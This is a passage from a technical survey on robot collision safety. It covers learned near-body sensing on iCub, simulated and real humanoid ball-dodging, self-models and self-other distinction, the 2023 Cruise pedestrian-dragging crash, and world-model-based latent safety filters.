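A theory of contact prediction alone has trouble explaining why a snake should draw a stronger response than an apple on the same path. Straka and colleagues account for this by penalizing missed predictions more heavily for dangerous things. This brings the prediction and value theories rather close, since a prediction weighted by its penalty is nearly a value. The difference would still matter to an engineer, because a value merges the two parts of collision risk, likelihood and severity, into one number. A robot that stored only that number could not distinguish a likely bump from an unlikely stabbing, which call for different responses.

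### A skin that learns what will touch it

Most robots have cameras but can't sense touch on their surface. In *Peripersonal Space and Margin of Safety around the Body*, Roncone, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) worked with iCub, a child-sized humanoid whose artificial skin consists of many small touch sensors, or taxels. They gave each taxel a receptive field that starts out blank and extends into the space in front of the taxel.

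The learning resembles keeping a tally. Whenever an object enters a taxel's field, the robot records the object's distance and time to contact, and then whether it touched that taxel. Suppose 15 objects have come within 10 centimetres of a taxel at 20 centimetres per second, half a second from contact, and 12 of them touched it. The estimated probability that the next such approach will end in contact is then 0.8. All the taxels do this at once, each from its own position.

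The robot gets some of the examples by touching itself, as babies start doing before birth. One of iCub's arms reaches for the other, and the taxels on the touched arm learn from the approaching finger. At first the robot works out the finger's path from its joint angles alone. Then it tracks the finger with its cameras, and finally it learns from any object that someone moves towards its skin.

Once the robot has learned the fields, it computes a single direction of movement from all the taxels whose predictions exceed a threshold. It moves along that direction to avoid the object, or the opposite way to reach for it. Because every taxel has a field, the robot can avoid or touch things with its elbow or forearm as well as its hand. Roncone and colleagues report that iCub learned the fields in real time and used them both to avoid objects and to reach for them.

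iCub learned which approaches end in touch, but Roncone and colleagues supplied the kinematic model of its arms, head and eyes and the position of every taxel. The robot needed both to convert camera images into distances from its skin, so a bent link would make the learned probabilities inaccurate too. The design still has an advantage over a planner that relies only on the model, because each contact adds to the taxels' data on which approaches end in touch.

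Roncone and colleagues describe an earlier system by Mittendorfer and Cheng that needed less information in advance. Each patch of the robot's skin contained an accelerometer and an infrared distance sensor. The robot moved its motors and recorded which way each patch went. It could then pull a patch away from an approaching object without a drawing of the arm. It still used a table of how its body moves, which it had learned one patch at a time. Bertoni and colleagues regard iCub and similar robots as impressive applications that add little to the understanding of neurons, because programmers wrote the equations directly.

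### Sixty-four sensors and a ball

Bufacchi and Iannetti asked in 2018 whether anyone could build an artificial agent that moves effectively without fields of this kind. Two groups have since trained humanoid robots to play a simple version of dodgeball, avoiding a thrown ball while staying on their feet. One group's robot had sensors all over its upper body, and the other's had a camera.

Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Move, Don't Think*, asked which near-body signals let a robot learn fastest. They simulated a Unitree H1-2 humanoid with 64 proximity sensors scattered over its surface. They launched balls 30 centimetres across at the robot from two to three metres away, at 4 to 6 metres per second, which left it roughly a third to three quarters of a second before impact. An attempt succeeded if the robot lasted three seconds without being hit or falling. They rewarded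 the robot for staying upright, staying in place, saving effort and surviving, but not for keeping clear of the ball, so that the reward would not favour one kind of sensor.

The study compared two types of sensor. A field sensor detects in all directions and returns one number, the distance to the nearest point of the ball. A ray sensor covers a 45-degree cone but returns an 8 by 8 grid of distances. At each moment, 64 field sensors produce 64 numbers, while 64 ray sensors produce 4,096. Every policy used the same small network, with two layers of 32 units, and trained for 3,000 iterations, or about 910 hours of simulated experience.

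The score was the success rate averaged over the whole of training, so it favours robots that learn early and is lower than the final success rate. With a sensing range of two metres, a robot that received the ball's exact position scored 0.584. A robot that received raw readings from the field sensors scored 0.522, about 89% of that. None of those readings contains a direction, but a ball near the left shoulder activates a different set of sensors from one near the right hip, and the network evidently learned how to respond to each combination. Robots that received raw readings from the ray sensors never scored above 0.02.

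The ray sensors had detected the ball. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues kept only the smallest of the 64 distances in each grid, the score at two metres rose from 0.02 to 0.299. The field sensors still did better than these simplified ray sensors, by 0.138 on average, which they attribute to the field sensors' wider coverage. At a range of half a metre, a field sensor that reported only whether the ball was near did better than one that gave its distance, presumably because a ball that close leaves little to decide except to move.

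They then tested whether it helps to know what will happen next. They trained a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next given an action, to forecast the sensor readings up to 0.9 seconds ahead and to flag the first contact. A policy received the present reading, the forecast reading and the contact flag together. All the policies here used ray sensors with a two-metre range:

| What the policy received | Numbers in the present reading | Iterations to reach 10% success | The same with a forecast added | Score without and with forecast |
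|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position of the ball | 3 | 338 | 625 | 0.51 and 0.39 |
| Smallest distance from each sensor | 64 | 770 | 1,738 | 0.30 and 0.16 |
| Learned compression of the grids | 512 | 1,613 | 1,725 | 0.14 and 0.10 |
| Raw grids | 4,096 | 2,970 | not tested | 0.02 |

The forecast slowed learning in every case, by a factor of 1.1 to 2.3 depending on the signal and the success rate used for comparison. The policies that used sensor readings ended up performing about as well with the forecast as without it.

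Errors in the forecast could be part of the reason. In a validation set, the world model flagged 96.9% of real contacts but also 16.2% of the moments without contact. Because moments without contact are far more common, more than half of its flags were false alarms. But errors are unlikely to be the whole reason, because the robot that received the ball's exact position plus its future position at impact also learned more slowly than the one that received the exact position alone. Kohlbrenner and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted the network from the information it needed. A robot that received only the future position learned nothing, apparently because it could not determine where the ball was coming from.

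The experiment shows that a simple controller can learn to dodge without forecasts of when or where it will be hit, but this finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A network of 32 units per layer has little capacity to use additional inputs. A larger one with more training might benefit from both the forecasts and the raw grids, which contain all the information in the simplified signals. Only one ball approached at a time, and it headed straight for the robot, so its current position was enough to predict most of its path. Forecasts would add more if the robot had to avoid a person who changes direction, or two people at once. The robot was also simulated, and its sensors had no noise, delay or failures.

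A preliminary study from the spring, Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Tactile and Proximity Sensors as Observation Priors for Humanoid Collision Avoidance*, shows how little computation this can take. Policies whose field sensors had a range of more than a metre settled within 1,000 iterations, or about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The paper also mentions that the simulator removed everything except the ball from the signals, including the robot's own body. On a real robot, a forearm sensor would detect the torso every time the arm swung past it, so the robot would have to discount its own body, as a robot with a camera must.

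These policies received the sensor readings, the joint angles and velocities, the tilt and rotation of the body, and their own previous command, but no map of the sensors. They had to learn which readings called for which movement. Whatever they learned about the body's layout is stored in their weights as an implicit self-model. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compare the overlapping fields of their sensors to those of peripersonal neurons. The comparison is fair for the layout, but the neurons' fields adapt to the speed of the object, while the robot's sensors had a fixed range.

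### Dodging with a camera

In *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) got a real humanoid, a Unitree G1, to dodge balls. The robot had a depth camera on its head and no proximity sensors on its skin. Its policy received four images at once, the newest and those from 0.06, 0.16 and 0.36 seconds before. Each was only 16 by 9 pixels, with everything except the ball blank, but together they were enough to show whether the ball was growing in view or drifting sideways. Kohlbrenner's policies without a forecast received input from only a single moment, so they could not measure the ball's speed.

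Information about the body came in during training. For every link i of the robot, the simulator calculated the gap hᵢ between the link and the ball, after subtracting the size of each and a small margin. The policy lost reward whenever

dhᵢ/dt + α hᵢ < 0

for the link in most danger. This is the control barrier condition again, with α in the place of γ, but here it only shapes the reward. At run time nothing checks the policy's commands. Yang and colleagues compared this "link" barrier with a stronger "joint" barrier, which calculates how each joint should move to keep the threatened part clear. They used the joint barrier in two ways, as a source of reward during training and as a live safety filter.

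In simulation, a robot that stood still escaped only 4% of the throws. The table gives the percentage of throws in which the ball did not touch the robot and the robot did not fall. The first figure in each cell is for single throws, and the second is for a series in which the robot had to walk back to its place after each throw.

| What the policy received | No barrier | Link barrier in training | Joint barrier in training | Joint barrier as live filter |
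|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state of the ball | 98, 96 | 88, 93 | 96, 95 | 99, 98 |
| Fixed head camera | 86, 86 | 90, 89 | 83, 76 | 97, 90 |
| Camera that follows the ball | 96, 92 | 95, 94 | 91, 90 | 97, 95 |

The live filter performed best with every kind of vision, but it used the ball's true position and speed from the simulator, which no camera on the real robot could measure accurately enough. Without the filter, the joint barrier made the robot with the fixed camera perform worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that the training required more precision than the policy's view of the ball allowed. A camera that kept the ball in view removed most of this loss, though in simulation the simulator also aimed that camera.

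The case for the link barrier is weaker. It raised the success rate of the policy using a fixed camera by three or four points, but lowered that of the policy given exact ball states by three to ten, and policies trained without the barrier already performed well. All the policies were rewarded for keeping the ball away from the robot's pelvis, and this reward seems to account for most of their success.

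Yang and colleagues ran the link-barrier policy on the real robot without further training. They threw 20 balls at it by hand from the front, and it dodged 19. With so few throws, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. Still, the result comes from a physical machine with noisy sensors, and the proximity-sensor study has no such evidence. Like Digit's learned walking controller, the policy relied on an explicit body model only during training.

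So a robot can dodge a ball without near-body sensors, as long as the ball is in its camera's view. But it may still use near-body fields to do so. Nobody has looked inside the network for units that respond when the ball approaches one limb, and Bufacchi's results suggest that such units could well have formed.

A person also showed the robot what counted as a threat by clicking on the ball in the camera image before the throws. A tracking program then followed the ball. The click made it easy to switch from a foam ball to a football, but a robot in a warehouse has to find threats itself. When the tracker lost the ball, the policy received an empty image. This prevented unnecessary leaps, but the policy couldn't distinguish a lost ball from an absent one.

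In both studies, the robot receives a reward for not being hit. Protecting people involves the same geometry, since the gap between a ball and an elbow closes in the same way whichever of them is moving, but the consequences are different. A humanoid that jumps out of a ball's path may land on the person beside it, and neither reward includes a penalty for that.

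## Self-models: what a controller represents about its own body

A policy that moves a robot's elbow out of a ball's path must contain some information about where the elbow is. Researchers call such information a self-model, but they also use the term for a file of link lengths and for a person's idea of who they are. The differences matter for safety because engineers can inspect and correct some kinds of self-model but not others. The table lists four meanings.

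| Meaning | Example | What happens when the body changes |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's geometric description | The link lengths and joint limits that come with an industrial arm | Someone has to edit it |
| A learned explicit body model | A three-dimensional body shape that a robot learned from camera images | The robot can collect new data and learn it again |
| Body information implicit in a policy | The effect of limb lengths on the weights of Digit's whole-body network | The policy needs more training, or has to detect the change through its sensors |
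| A concept of oneself | A person's belief that they are tall | The person notices the change or hears about it |

Geometric descriptions and learned body models are both explicit self-models, while the information in a policy's weights is an implicit one. A concept of oneself is different, and robots can avoid collisions without it. In 1988, the psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished five selves, ranging from the "ecological" self that perceives and acts to the "conceptual" self. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues, 2020) describes a more basic "minimal self", consisting of the sense of causing an action and the sense of being the one who undergoes an experience. A language model can produce the sentence "I am a robot arm" without any information about where the elbow is. Digit's walking controller can't produce sentences,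 but it keeps the robot upright.

### Comparison with the body schema

Neuroscientists use "body schema" for the brain's representation of the body's structure and position, which guides movement mostly without awareness. They contrast it with the body image, which covers what people perceive, believe and feel about their bodies. In *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, the roboticist Hoffmann (2020) warns that both are umbrella terms for a range of observations, and nobody has identified a single mechanism behind either.

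An engineer's description serves the same purpose as the body schema but has little else in common with it. The standard model of the humanoid iCub uses four numbers for each link, two lengths and two angles, and each number is supposed to equal a physical quantity. The model doesn't depend on the senses and stays the same until someone recalibrates it. The body schema combines touch, vision and proprioception, and can change within minutes. In the rubber-hand illusion, for example, people watch an experimenter stroke a rubber hand in time with strokes on their own hidden hand, and soon misjudge where their own hand is.

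Hoffmann therefore thinks robots' models are closer to an extreme form of the body image. He compares robots to Ian Waterman, a man who lost the sense of touch and limb position below the neck and had to rely on explicit knowledge of his body.

Body information in a policy is more like the body schema. Its only test is whether the action succeeds, so it may be distorted or incomplete without anyone noticing. It also tends to be task-specific. In *Body schema or the body as its own best model*, Hoffmann (2022) gives the example of a network that learned to grasp objects directly from camera images, and expects that a different task would need a different network.

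Learned explicit models have features of both. Like the body schema, they come from experience and can adapt, but they remain separate from the controller. Some can learn any arrangement of limbs, which makes them more flexible than the brain in this respect. Some people born without a limb feel a phantom one, which suggests that the human brain's basic map of the body is partly innate.

The octopus suggests that a body model may need to contain very little. Researchers have found no map of the body in its central nervous system. One hypothesis, based on a simulated arm and muscle recordings, is that an octopus reaches by bending its arm, pointing the base at the target and sending the bend towards the tip until the suckers touch something. If so, it may not need to know how long its arm is. However, the reach ends in contact, which is harmless for a soft arm in water but not for a metal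 arm near a person.

### Robots that learn their own shape

The simplest form of learning is calibration, in which a robot corrects numbers in a model it already has. When iCub's hands touch each other, the model should place them at the same point. If it places them a centimetre apart, at least one length or angle is wrong. Software can then adjust the numbers to minimise the gaps across many postures. Hoffmann (2021), in *Learning Body Models*, suspects that infants also learn about their bodies largely by touching themselves. From about 19 weeks of gestation, fetuses open their mouths before their hands reach them.

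Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's four-legged robot of 2006 had to learn how its limbs fitted together. It tried movements and compared its touch, tilt and ground-clearance readings with those from simulated bodies with different layouts. The layout whose readings matched best became its self-model. The self-model was meant to help the robot recover from damage. After losing part of a leg, the robot could search for a layout that matched its damaged body and use it to find another way of walking. It still started with a lot of information, because the engineers had supplied a physics simulator with copies of its limbs, motors, sensors and surroundings.

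Later work relied less on this kind of preparation. In 2019, Kwiatkowski and Lipson presented a self-model that was not specific to one task. In 2022, they worked with Boyuan Chen and Carl Vondrick to describe a robot that learned a visual model of its whole body. In 2025, Hu, Boyuan Chen and Lipson used egocentric images, taken from the robot's own viewpoint, to predict how the robot would move and to adapt to changes. In another 2025 paper, an arm with four joints learned to build a simulation of itself, on the assumption that no other body was in view.

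### Which body is mine?

That assumption fails in a warehouse aisle, where the images may also show workers and other robots. A robot that learns its shape from such images must first determine which body is its own, which seems to require a model of that body. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, solved this problem by matching joint readings to images. Similarly, babies three to five months old detect whether the limb movements they see match the ones they feel.

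The robot was a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, and a fixed camera filmed it from 1.9 metres away. A ready-made program cut out the silhouettes of the two bodies in each image. One network turned the robot's joint angles and heading into a short list of numbers, and another did the same for each silhouette. The more similar a silhouette's list was to the posture's list, the better the silhouette matched the posture.

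The training relied on timing rather than labels to identify the robot's silhouette. The joint readings from one moment should match a silhouette in the image from that moment, but probably none in images from other moments. The networks received 32 images at a time and learned to match each set of readings to the image from the same moment. A bystander's silhouette helps little with this matching because it changes independently of the robot's joints. The method would presumably work less well if the bystander copied the robot's movements.

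To compare the readings with an image, the software blends the two silhouettes' lists, giving most weight to the better match. If their similarities to the readings are s₁ and s₂, the weight of silhouette 1 is

w₁ = exp(s₁ / τ) / [exp(s₁ / τ) + exp(s₂ / τ)]

where τ sets how decisive the choice is. With similarities of 0.80 and 0.79 and τ at 0.003, the better match gets 97% of the weight. With τ at 0.3 it gets 51%, so the bystander counts almost as much as the robot. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 99.7% to 68.8% when they made this change.

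They tested the method on real images of the robot with a person and on simulated images of two identical robots. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Robot and person | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| The same with equal weights | 75.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 59.4% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.0% | 48.8% |
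| InstructBLIP | 46.9% | 51.3% |

The result for identical robots matters more, because there the networks could not rely on the robot looking different from a person. The comparison with the four vision-language models is less fair, because they received the joint angles and the images but no training on this robot. In the images with a person, a model that always picked the robot would have scored 100%, so the low scores there may be partly due to how the researchers posed the question.

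The task was also easier than it would be in a real aisle. There were never more than two bodies, and Chen and colleagues paired the simulated robots at random, so their postures usually differed. Two Digits lifting bins side by side could have nearly the same posture. The camera stood in front of the robot and showed its whole body, whereas a camera on the robot's head would mostly show its arms.

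### From silhouettes to a body model

Chen and colleagues then used the selected silhouettes to train a three-dimensional body model, without giving it any link lengths or drawings. The model is a network that takes a point in space and the robot's posture and position, and outputs a density, which is high if the point is inside the body. To compare this with a flat silhouette, the software follows a line from the camera through each pixel and computes how much of the line's light the body would block. Leaving out a correction for visibility, the result is

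M = T₁α₁ + T₂α₂ + T₃α₃ + …

where α is the share of light blocked at each step along the line and T is the share that gets that far. If three steps block 0, 50% and 80%, M is 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9, so the pixel probably belongs to the robot. Training reduces the squared difference between M and the silhouette, which is 1 inside the body and 0 outside.

Mislabelled bodies do damage here because, with a squared error, the best prediction for a pixel is the average of its labels. Suppose that 90% of the selected silhouettes show the robot and the rest show a bystander who always stands in the same place. The model then predicts 0.9 where the robot is and 0.1 where the bystander is, so the bystander appears faintly in the prediction. If only half the silhouettes are right, the model predicts 0.5 for both and can no longer separate them. A bystander who moves around appears fainter and more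 spread out.

To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues deliberately swapped some of the silhouettes. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true silhouettes, dividing the area the two share by the area that either covers:

| Correct silhouettes | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.90 |

The overlap was also 0.90 with the silhouettes the robot had selected for itself. However, the swaps were random. Real mistakes might cluster in certain postures, such as standing with both arms down, and could make the model inaccurate for those postures while overall accuracy stayed high.

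A ghost in the self-model can make a robot too cautious or dangerous. A planner that uses the model to keep the body away from obstacles would treat the body as larger than it is and reject some safe movements. But if the software uses the same model to remove the robot from its camera images before looking for obstacles, it may also remove a person in the area the ghost covers.

Chen and colleagues tested the finished model on the real robot. For each reach towards a night-light on a table, software adjusted seven joint angles of the left arm until the hand's position in the model matched the light's. In 44 of 50 attempts the hand came within 100 millimetres, which was close enough to switch the light on. The average distance was 51 millimetres. A designer who relied on this model near people would have to add at least that much to the separation distance, in the term for error in the robot's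 position.

In a harder test, the light was behind a board with a round hole 200 millimetres across. A planner tried out arm postures and rejected those in which the modelled body overlapped the board. The hand reached the light in 10 of 14 trials, so the true success rate could plausibly be from 45% to 88%. The hand is about 115 millimetres wide, which leaves 42 millimetres on either side when it is centred in the hole. That clearance is smaller than the average error in the reaching test. Trials were scored by distance to the light, whether or not the arm brushed the board.

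The model also contains no masses or forces. A self-model of this kind can predict where the arm will be, but not whether the robot will fall on someone. When the robot copied whole-body poses from a person, its body parts ended up 36 millimetres from their targets on average, but it needed support to stay upright.

### A finger below the reported tip

An explicit self-model can be accurate and still leave out the part of the robot that hits something. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026), a language model controlled a simulated six-joint arm through nine software tools. Some measured the scene, and others moved the gripper tip to a given position. The model followed written instructions that included facts about its body, such as its reach of 0.12 to 0.46 metres from the base. A second language model rewrote the instructions after each round of practice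 and had to cite a tool measurement for every fact about the body.

With a limit of 14 requests to the language model per task, the agent completed 42 of 99 trials on unfamiliar kinds of task using its original instructions, and 18 to 42 more using each of five rewritten sets. Most of the gain came from packing more movements into each request. Knowledge of the body contributed little, and a human-written description of the body added only six completed trials.

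Across all the tests on unfamiliar tasks, the gripper touched the table seven times. Yang and Xu replayed each case and found that the rear of the right finger had always touched first. When the gripper points straight down, this part is 12 millimetres below the tip position that the tools report. In six cases the agent had moved the tip to 12 millimetres above the table. This left a fraction of a millimetre beneath the finger, and the movement of the gripper as it closed was enough to make contact.

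In the seventh case the gripper was tilted by 8.5 degrees, and the finger touched the table with the tip still 20 millimetres above it. If the same point made contact, it must be about 55 millimetres to the side of the tip, since

12 cos 8.5° + 55 sin 8.5° ≈ 20

The software therefore needed the shape of the gripper to compute the lowest point at any angle. Adding 12 millimetres to every height would not have been enough.

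The agent had no way to learn this. Its instructions had to cite a measurement, which kept out guesses but also excluded any information about the finger, because no tool measured it. The instructions could have included a general rule to leave more space, but the agent had no basis for choosing how much. The simulator did contain the finger's exact geometry, because it could not have registered the contacts without it. Yang and Xu conclude that the software that moves the arm should reject any command that would bring any part of the gripper too close to the table, and that the agent should not be able to change this check.

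All seven contacts happened with the improved instructions. The agent made fewer grasps with the original instructions because it ran out of requests more often, so the contacts don't show that the improved ones made each grasp riskier. Yang and Xu recorded 43 other unsafe trials, mostly during validation, but did not trace their causes. All of this was in simulation, where the worst outcome was a finger touching the table, whereas a real robot's finger could touch someone's hand.

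### A collision on the wrong side of the car

A vehicle's body can also block the sensors that should show what it has hit. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian at about 35 kilometres per hour and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

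Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis that it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent, with many pages blacked out, as part of a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together a more critical account, but from the same documents. Their timelines give these events after the impact:

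| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the others', and the software enters a fault mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

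Exponent traced the second movement to a mistake about which part of the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. According to the passage quoted by The Autopian, a car website, the lidar detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision, whereas a frontal one should have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but a map error made that position appear unacceptable.

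The software got the pedestrian's position relative to the car's body wrong. Better recognition of people would not have fixed this, according to Exponent. The software had classified her correctly only some of the time, but after a collision it treated anything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

An explicit model of the car could have helped in two ways. It could have marked the area near the bumper that the lidar cannot cover, so that a person who disappeared there was treated as possibly under the car instead of beside it. It could also have predicted how fast the wheels should turn. Koopman estimates that the spinning wheel was turning at perhaps 20 miles per hour, while the car never exceeded 7.7 during the pullover. The software did respond to the mismatch between the wheels, and stopped the car before it could drag the woman as far as 30 metres. But it treated the mismatch as a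 fault in the car and not as a sign that someone was trapped, even though a side camera had her lower legs in view the whole time.

A simpler rule, that the car stay still after a collision, would also have prevented the dragging. To follow it, the car would only have had to detect that it had hit something, without working out where. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from its remote operators. According to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise described the defect in similar terms when it recalled its software that November, saying the car might pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

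That rule works better for a car than for an arm or a humanoid. An arm that has pinned someone's hand against a table will keep pressing if it holds its position, and a humanoid may need to take a step to avoid falling on the person it has bumped into. To move away safely, either robot needs to know which part of its body is touching the person and which way that part will move.

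## World models: predicting harm before acting

Before a robot moves away from someone it has touched, its software should ideally predict how each possible movement would affect that person. World models make these predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and use them to try out actions in advance.

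Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the usual parts. An encoder compresses what the robot has observed, such as camera images and joint readings, into a list of numbers called a latent state. A dynamics predictor takes that latent state and a proposed action, and outputs the next latent state:

z_t = encoder(observations up to time t)

z_{t+1} ≈ predictor(z_t, a_t)

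Some models also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image. The software can predict the effects of a series of actions many steps ahead by repeatedly feeding the predictor its own output. Researchers call this series of predictions an imagined trajectory.

To predict whether an action will cause harm, a world model needs that action as an input. A model trained on ordinary video can predict what will probably happen next, but it averages over whatever the people in the videos did, so it can't compare the robot's possible actions.

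To choose a movement, the software predicts the results of many candidate sequences of actions and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. The robot carries out only the first action, then takes a new image and plans again, which limits the build-up of errors. The software can also reject any sequence that it predicts will pass through a harmful state. For example, a robot reaching for a cup might take a curved path because the model predicts that its forearm would knock over a glass on the straight one.

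The encoder may discard information that matters for safety. If it outputs the same number for every image, the model can predict the next latent state perfectly, but the prediction contains no information about the scene. A less extreme encoder might represent the shelves but omit a fingertip. Zhu calls a latent state "control sufficient" if an agent can do its task as well using only that state as it could using everything it has observed. But if the task's reward includes no penalty for injury, a latent state that omits people can still be control sufficient. Training with a decoder helps because the latent state must then contain enough information to reconstruct the scene, although this also includes shadows and textures.

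Learning to predict can also benefit a controller that makes no predictions while it acts. Zhu cites Fast-WAM, which learned to generate both actions and future video but performs competitively when it generates only the actions. However, if the controller skips the prediction, a safety filter has no predicted future to check.

### What the model contains of the robot

Most world models have no separate part for the robot's body. The arm appears in the camera images along with the table, and the joint readings are added to the input as a few more numbers. In one model described below, the latent state includes 256 image patches with 384 numbers each, none of which is the length of the forearm. The predictor has to learn from examples how each command changes the patches that show the arm. It learns an implicit self-model that holds for one body. Zhu's account assumes a fixed body for simplicity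 and suggests adding a variable to describe the body if it can change.

Models that generate video often deform the robot's body. *RoboProbe* (2026), a test of physical plausibility, used 333 videos that three models generated from a starting image and an instruction. The robot's body was deformed in 219 of them (66%), and objects were deformed in 97. Some deformations may not matter for a task, but if the forearm stretches or bends in the prediction, any clearance measured from it is unreliable. A designer could avoid this by computing the arm's future position with forward kinematics and using the world model only for the rest of the scene.

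### Finding doomed states in a learned model

The reachability analysis described earlier requires an equation for how the state changes. Nobody has a practical equation for an open bag of sweets in a robot's gripper. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a world model instead. They built their latent safety filter in five steps:

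1. They recorded the robot's movements, including failures, and trained a world model on the recordings.
2. They labelled the images in which a failure had visibly happened.
3. They trained a classifier to give a latent state z a positive score, ℓ(z), if it was safe and a negative one if it was a failure.
4. They used reinforcement learning on imagined trajectories to estimate how safe each state would remain if the robot did its best to avoid failure.
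5. They connected the filter to the robot's controller, so that it checks each command and replaces the dangerous ones.

The fourth step finds the doomed states. Apart from a discount that helps the learning settle, the value it estimates is

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. Suppose the bag is still full and ℓ(z) is 0.5. If the best action leads to a state with a value of 0.3, then V is 0.3 and the robot can still prevent a spill. If even the best action leads to −0.4, then V is −0.4, and the sweets will spill although none has fallen out yet.

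While the robot works, the filter predicts the state that would follow the controller's next command. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action its own policy rates safest. Training this policy causes no further spills, because the trial and error happens inside the world model.

The method lacks the guarantee of exact reachability analysis because it uses the average predicted outcome instead of the worst case, and its neural network only approximates V. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine. Even a perfect solution would protect the robot only from failures that its own representation of the world captures.

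### Blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a problem with a known answer, in which a simulated car had to steer around an obstacle at a constant speed. The filter received only images and the car's heading. It wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. For a similar filter that received the car's exact position, the figures were 1.1% and 0.8%. Learning from images therefore reduced accuracy only slightly here, though 2,000 random drives had covered this small world thoroughly.

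In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, so a filter that prevented all contact would have made the task impossible. The table shows the results from 50 starting positions. The risk-limit filter used the same world model but blocked actions whose estimated risk was above a fixed limit.

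| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.10 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter cut the number of runs with a fallen block from 18 to 10, a difference small enough that chance may explain part of it. With the stricter risk limit, the filter stopped most of the work, and blocks still fell in 22% of runs. In one recorded sequence, the value function was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't register a failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

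In the hardware test, a Franka arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag without a spill and 150 of spilling. They also trained a deliberately bad controller on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing fell out. With an unsealed bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and in three of those it spilled only one sweet each time. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%.

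The filter did not hamper a good controller, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it. It also worked when a person steered the arm by remote control. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end, slowed sideways swings and did not interfere with a lift by the open end.

### When the prediction is wrong

If a world model wrongly predicts a harmless outcome, the filter lets a dangerous action through. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a movement known to cause spills, using bags new to the filter. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer and more papery, although with the classic bag it intervened before the spill, too late to prevent it. Their explanation is that the encoder represented the bags as similar, but the predictor had learned only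 how Skittles bags move.

Gaps in the training data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could save the car. That error wastes time, but a gap in the recorded failures is worse, because the model cannot learn what a failure is like without examples of it.

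This is a serious obstacle to using the method to protect people, because a laboratory can't record 150 crushed hands the way it can record 150 spilled bags of sweets. It could use dummies or a simulator, but a dummy may differ from a person in ways that matter, as the M&M's bags differed from the Skittles bags. The Shanghai AI Laboratory team likewise warns that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

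In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on drives that never entered a forbidden area, then had it predict a drive into that area. In the predicted images, the car jumped out of the area to a safe place. The model had turned an unfamiliar situation into a familiar one, so a filter using it would have let the car drive in.

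The software has to check whether the combination of present state and action is familiar. Checking only whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't help much, because a false prediction can look ordinary. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a filter that checked only states recognised 56% of the unsafe ones, while one that checked states together with actions recognised 87%.

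Seo and colleagues' own method recognised 95%. They train several predictors on the same data and measure how much they disagree:

u = H(all predictions pooled) − average H(each prediction)

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. If every predictor gives the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The outcome is hard to predict, but the predictors have learned how variable it is. If each predictor gives a narrow range and the ranges differ, u is large, which suggests that the training data did not cover this case.

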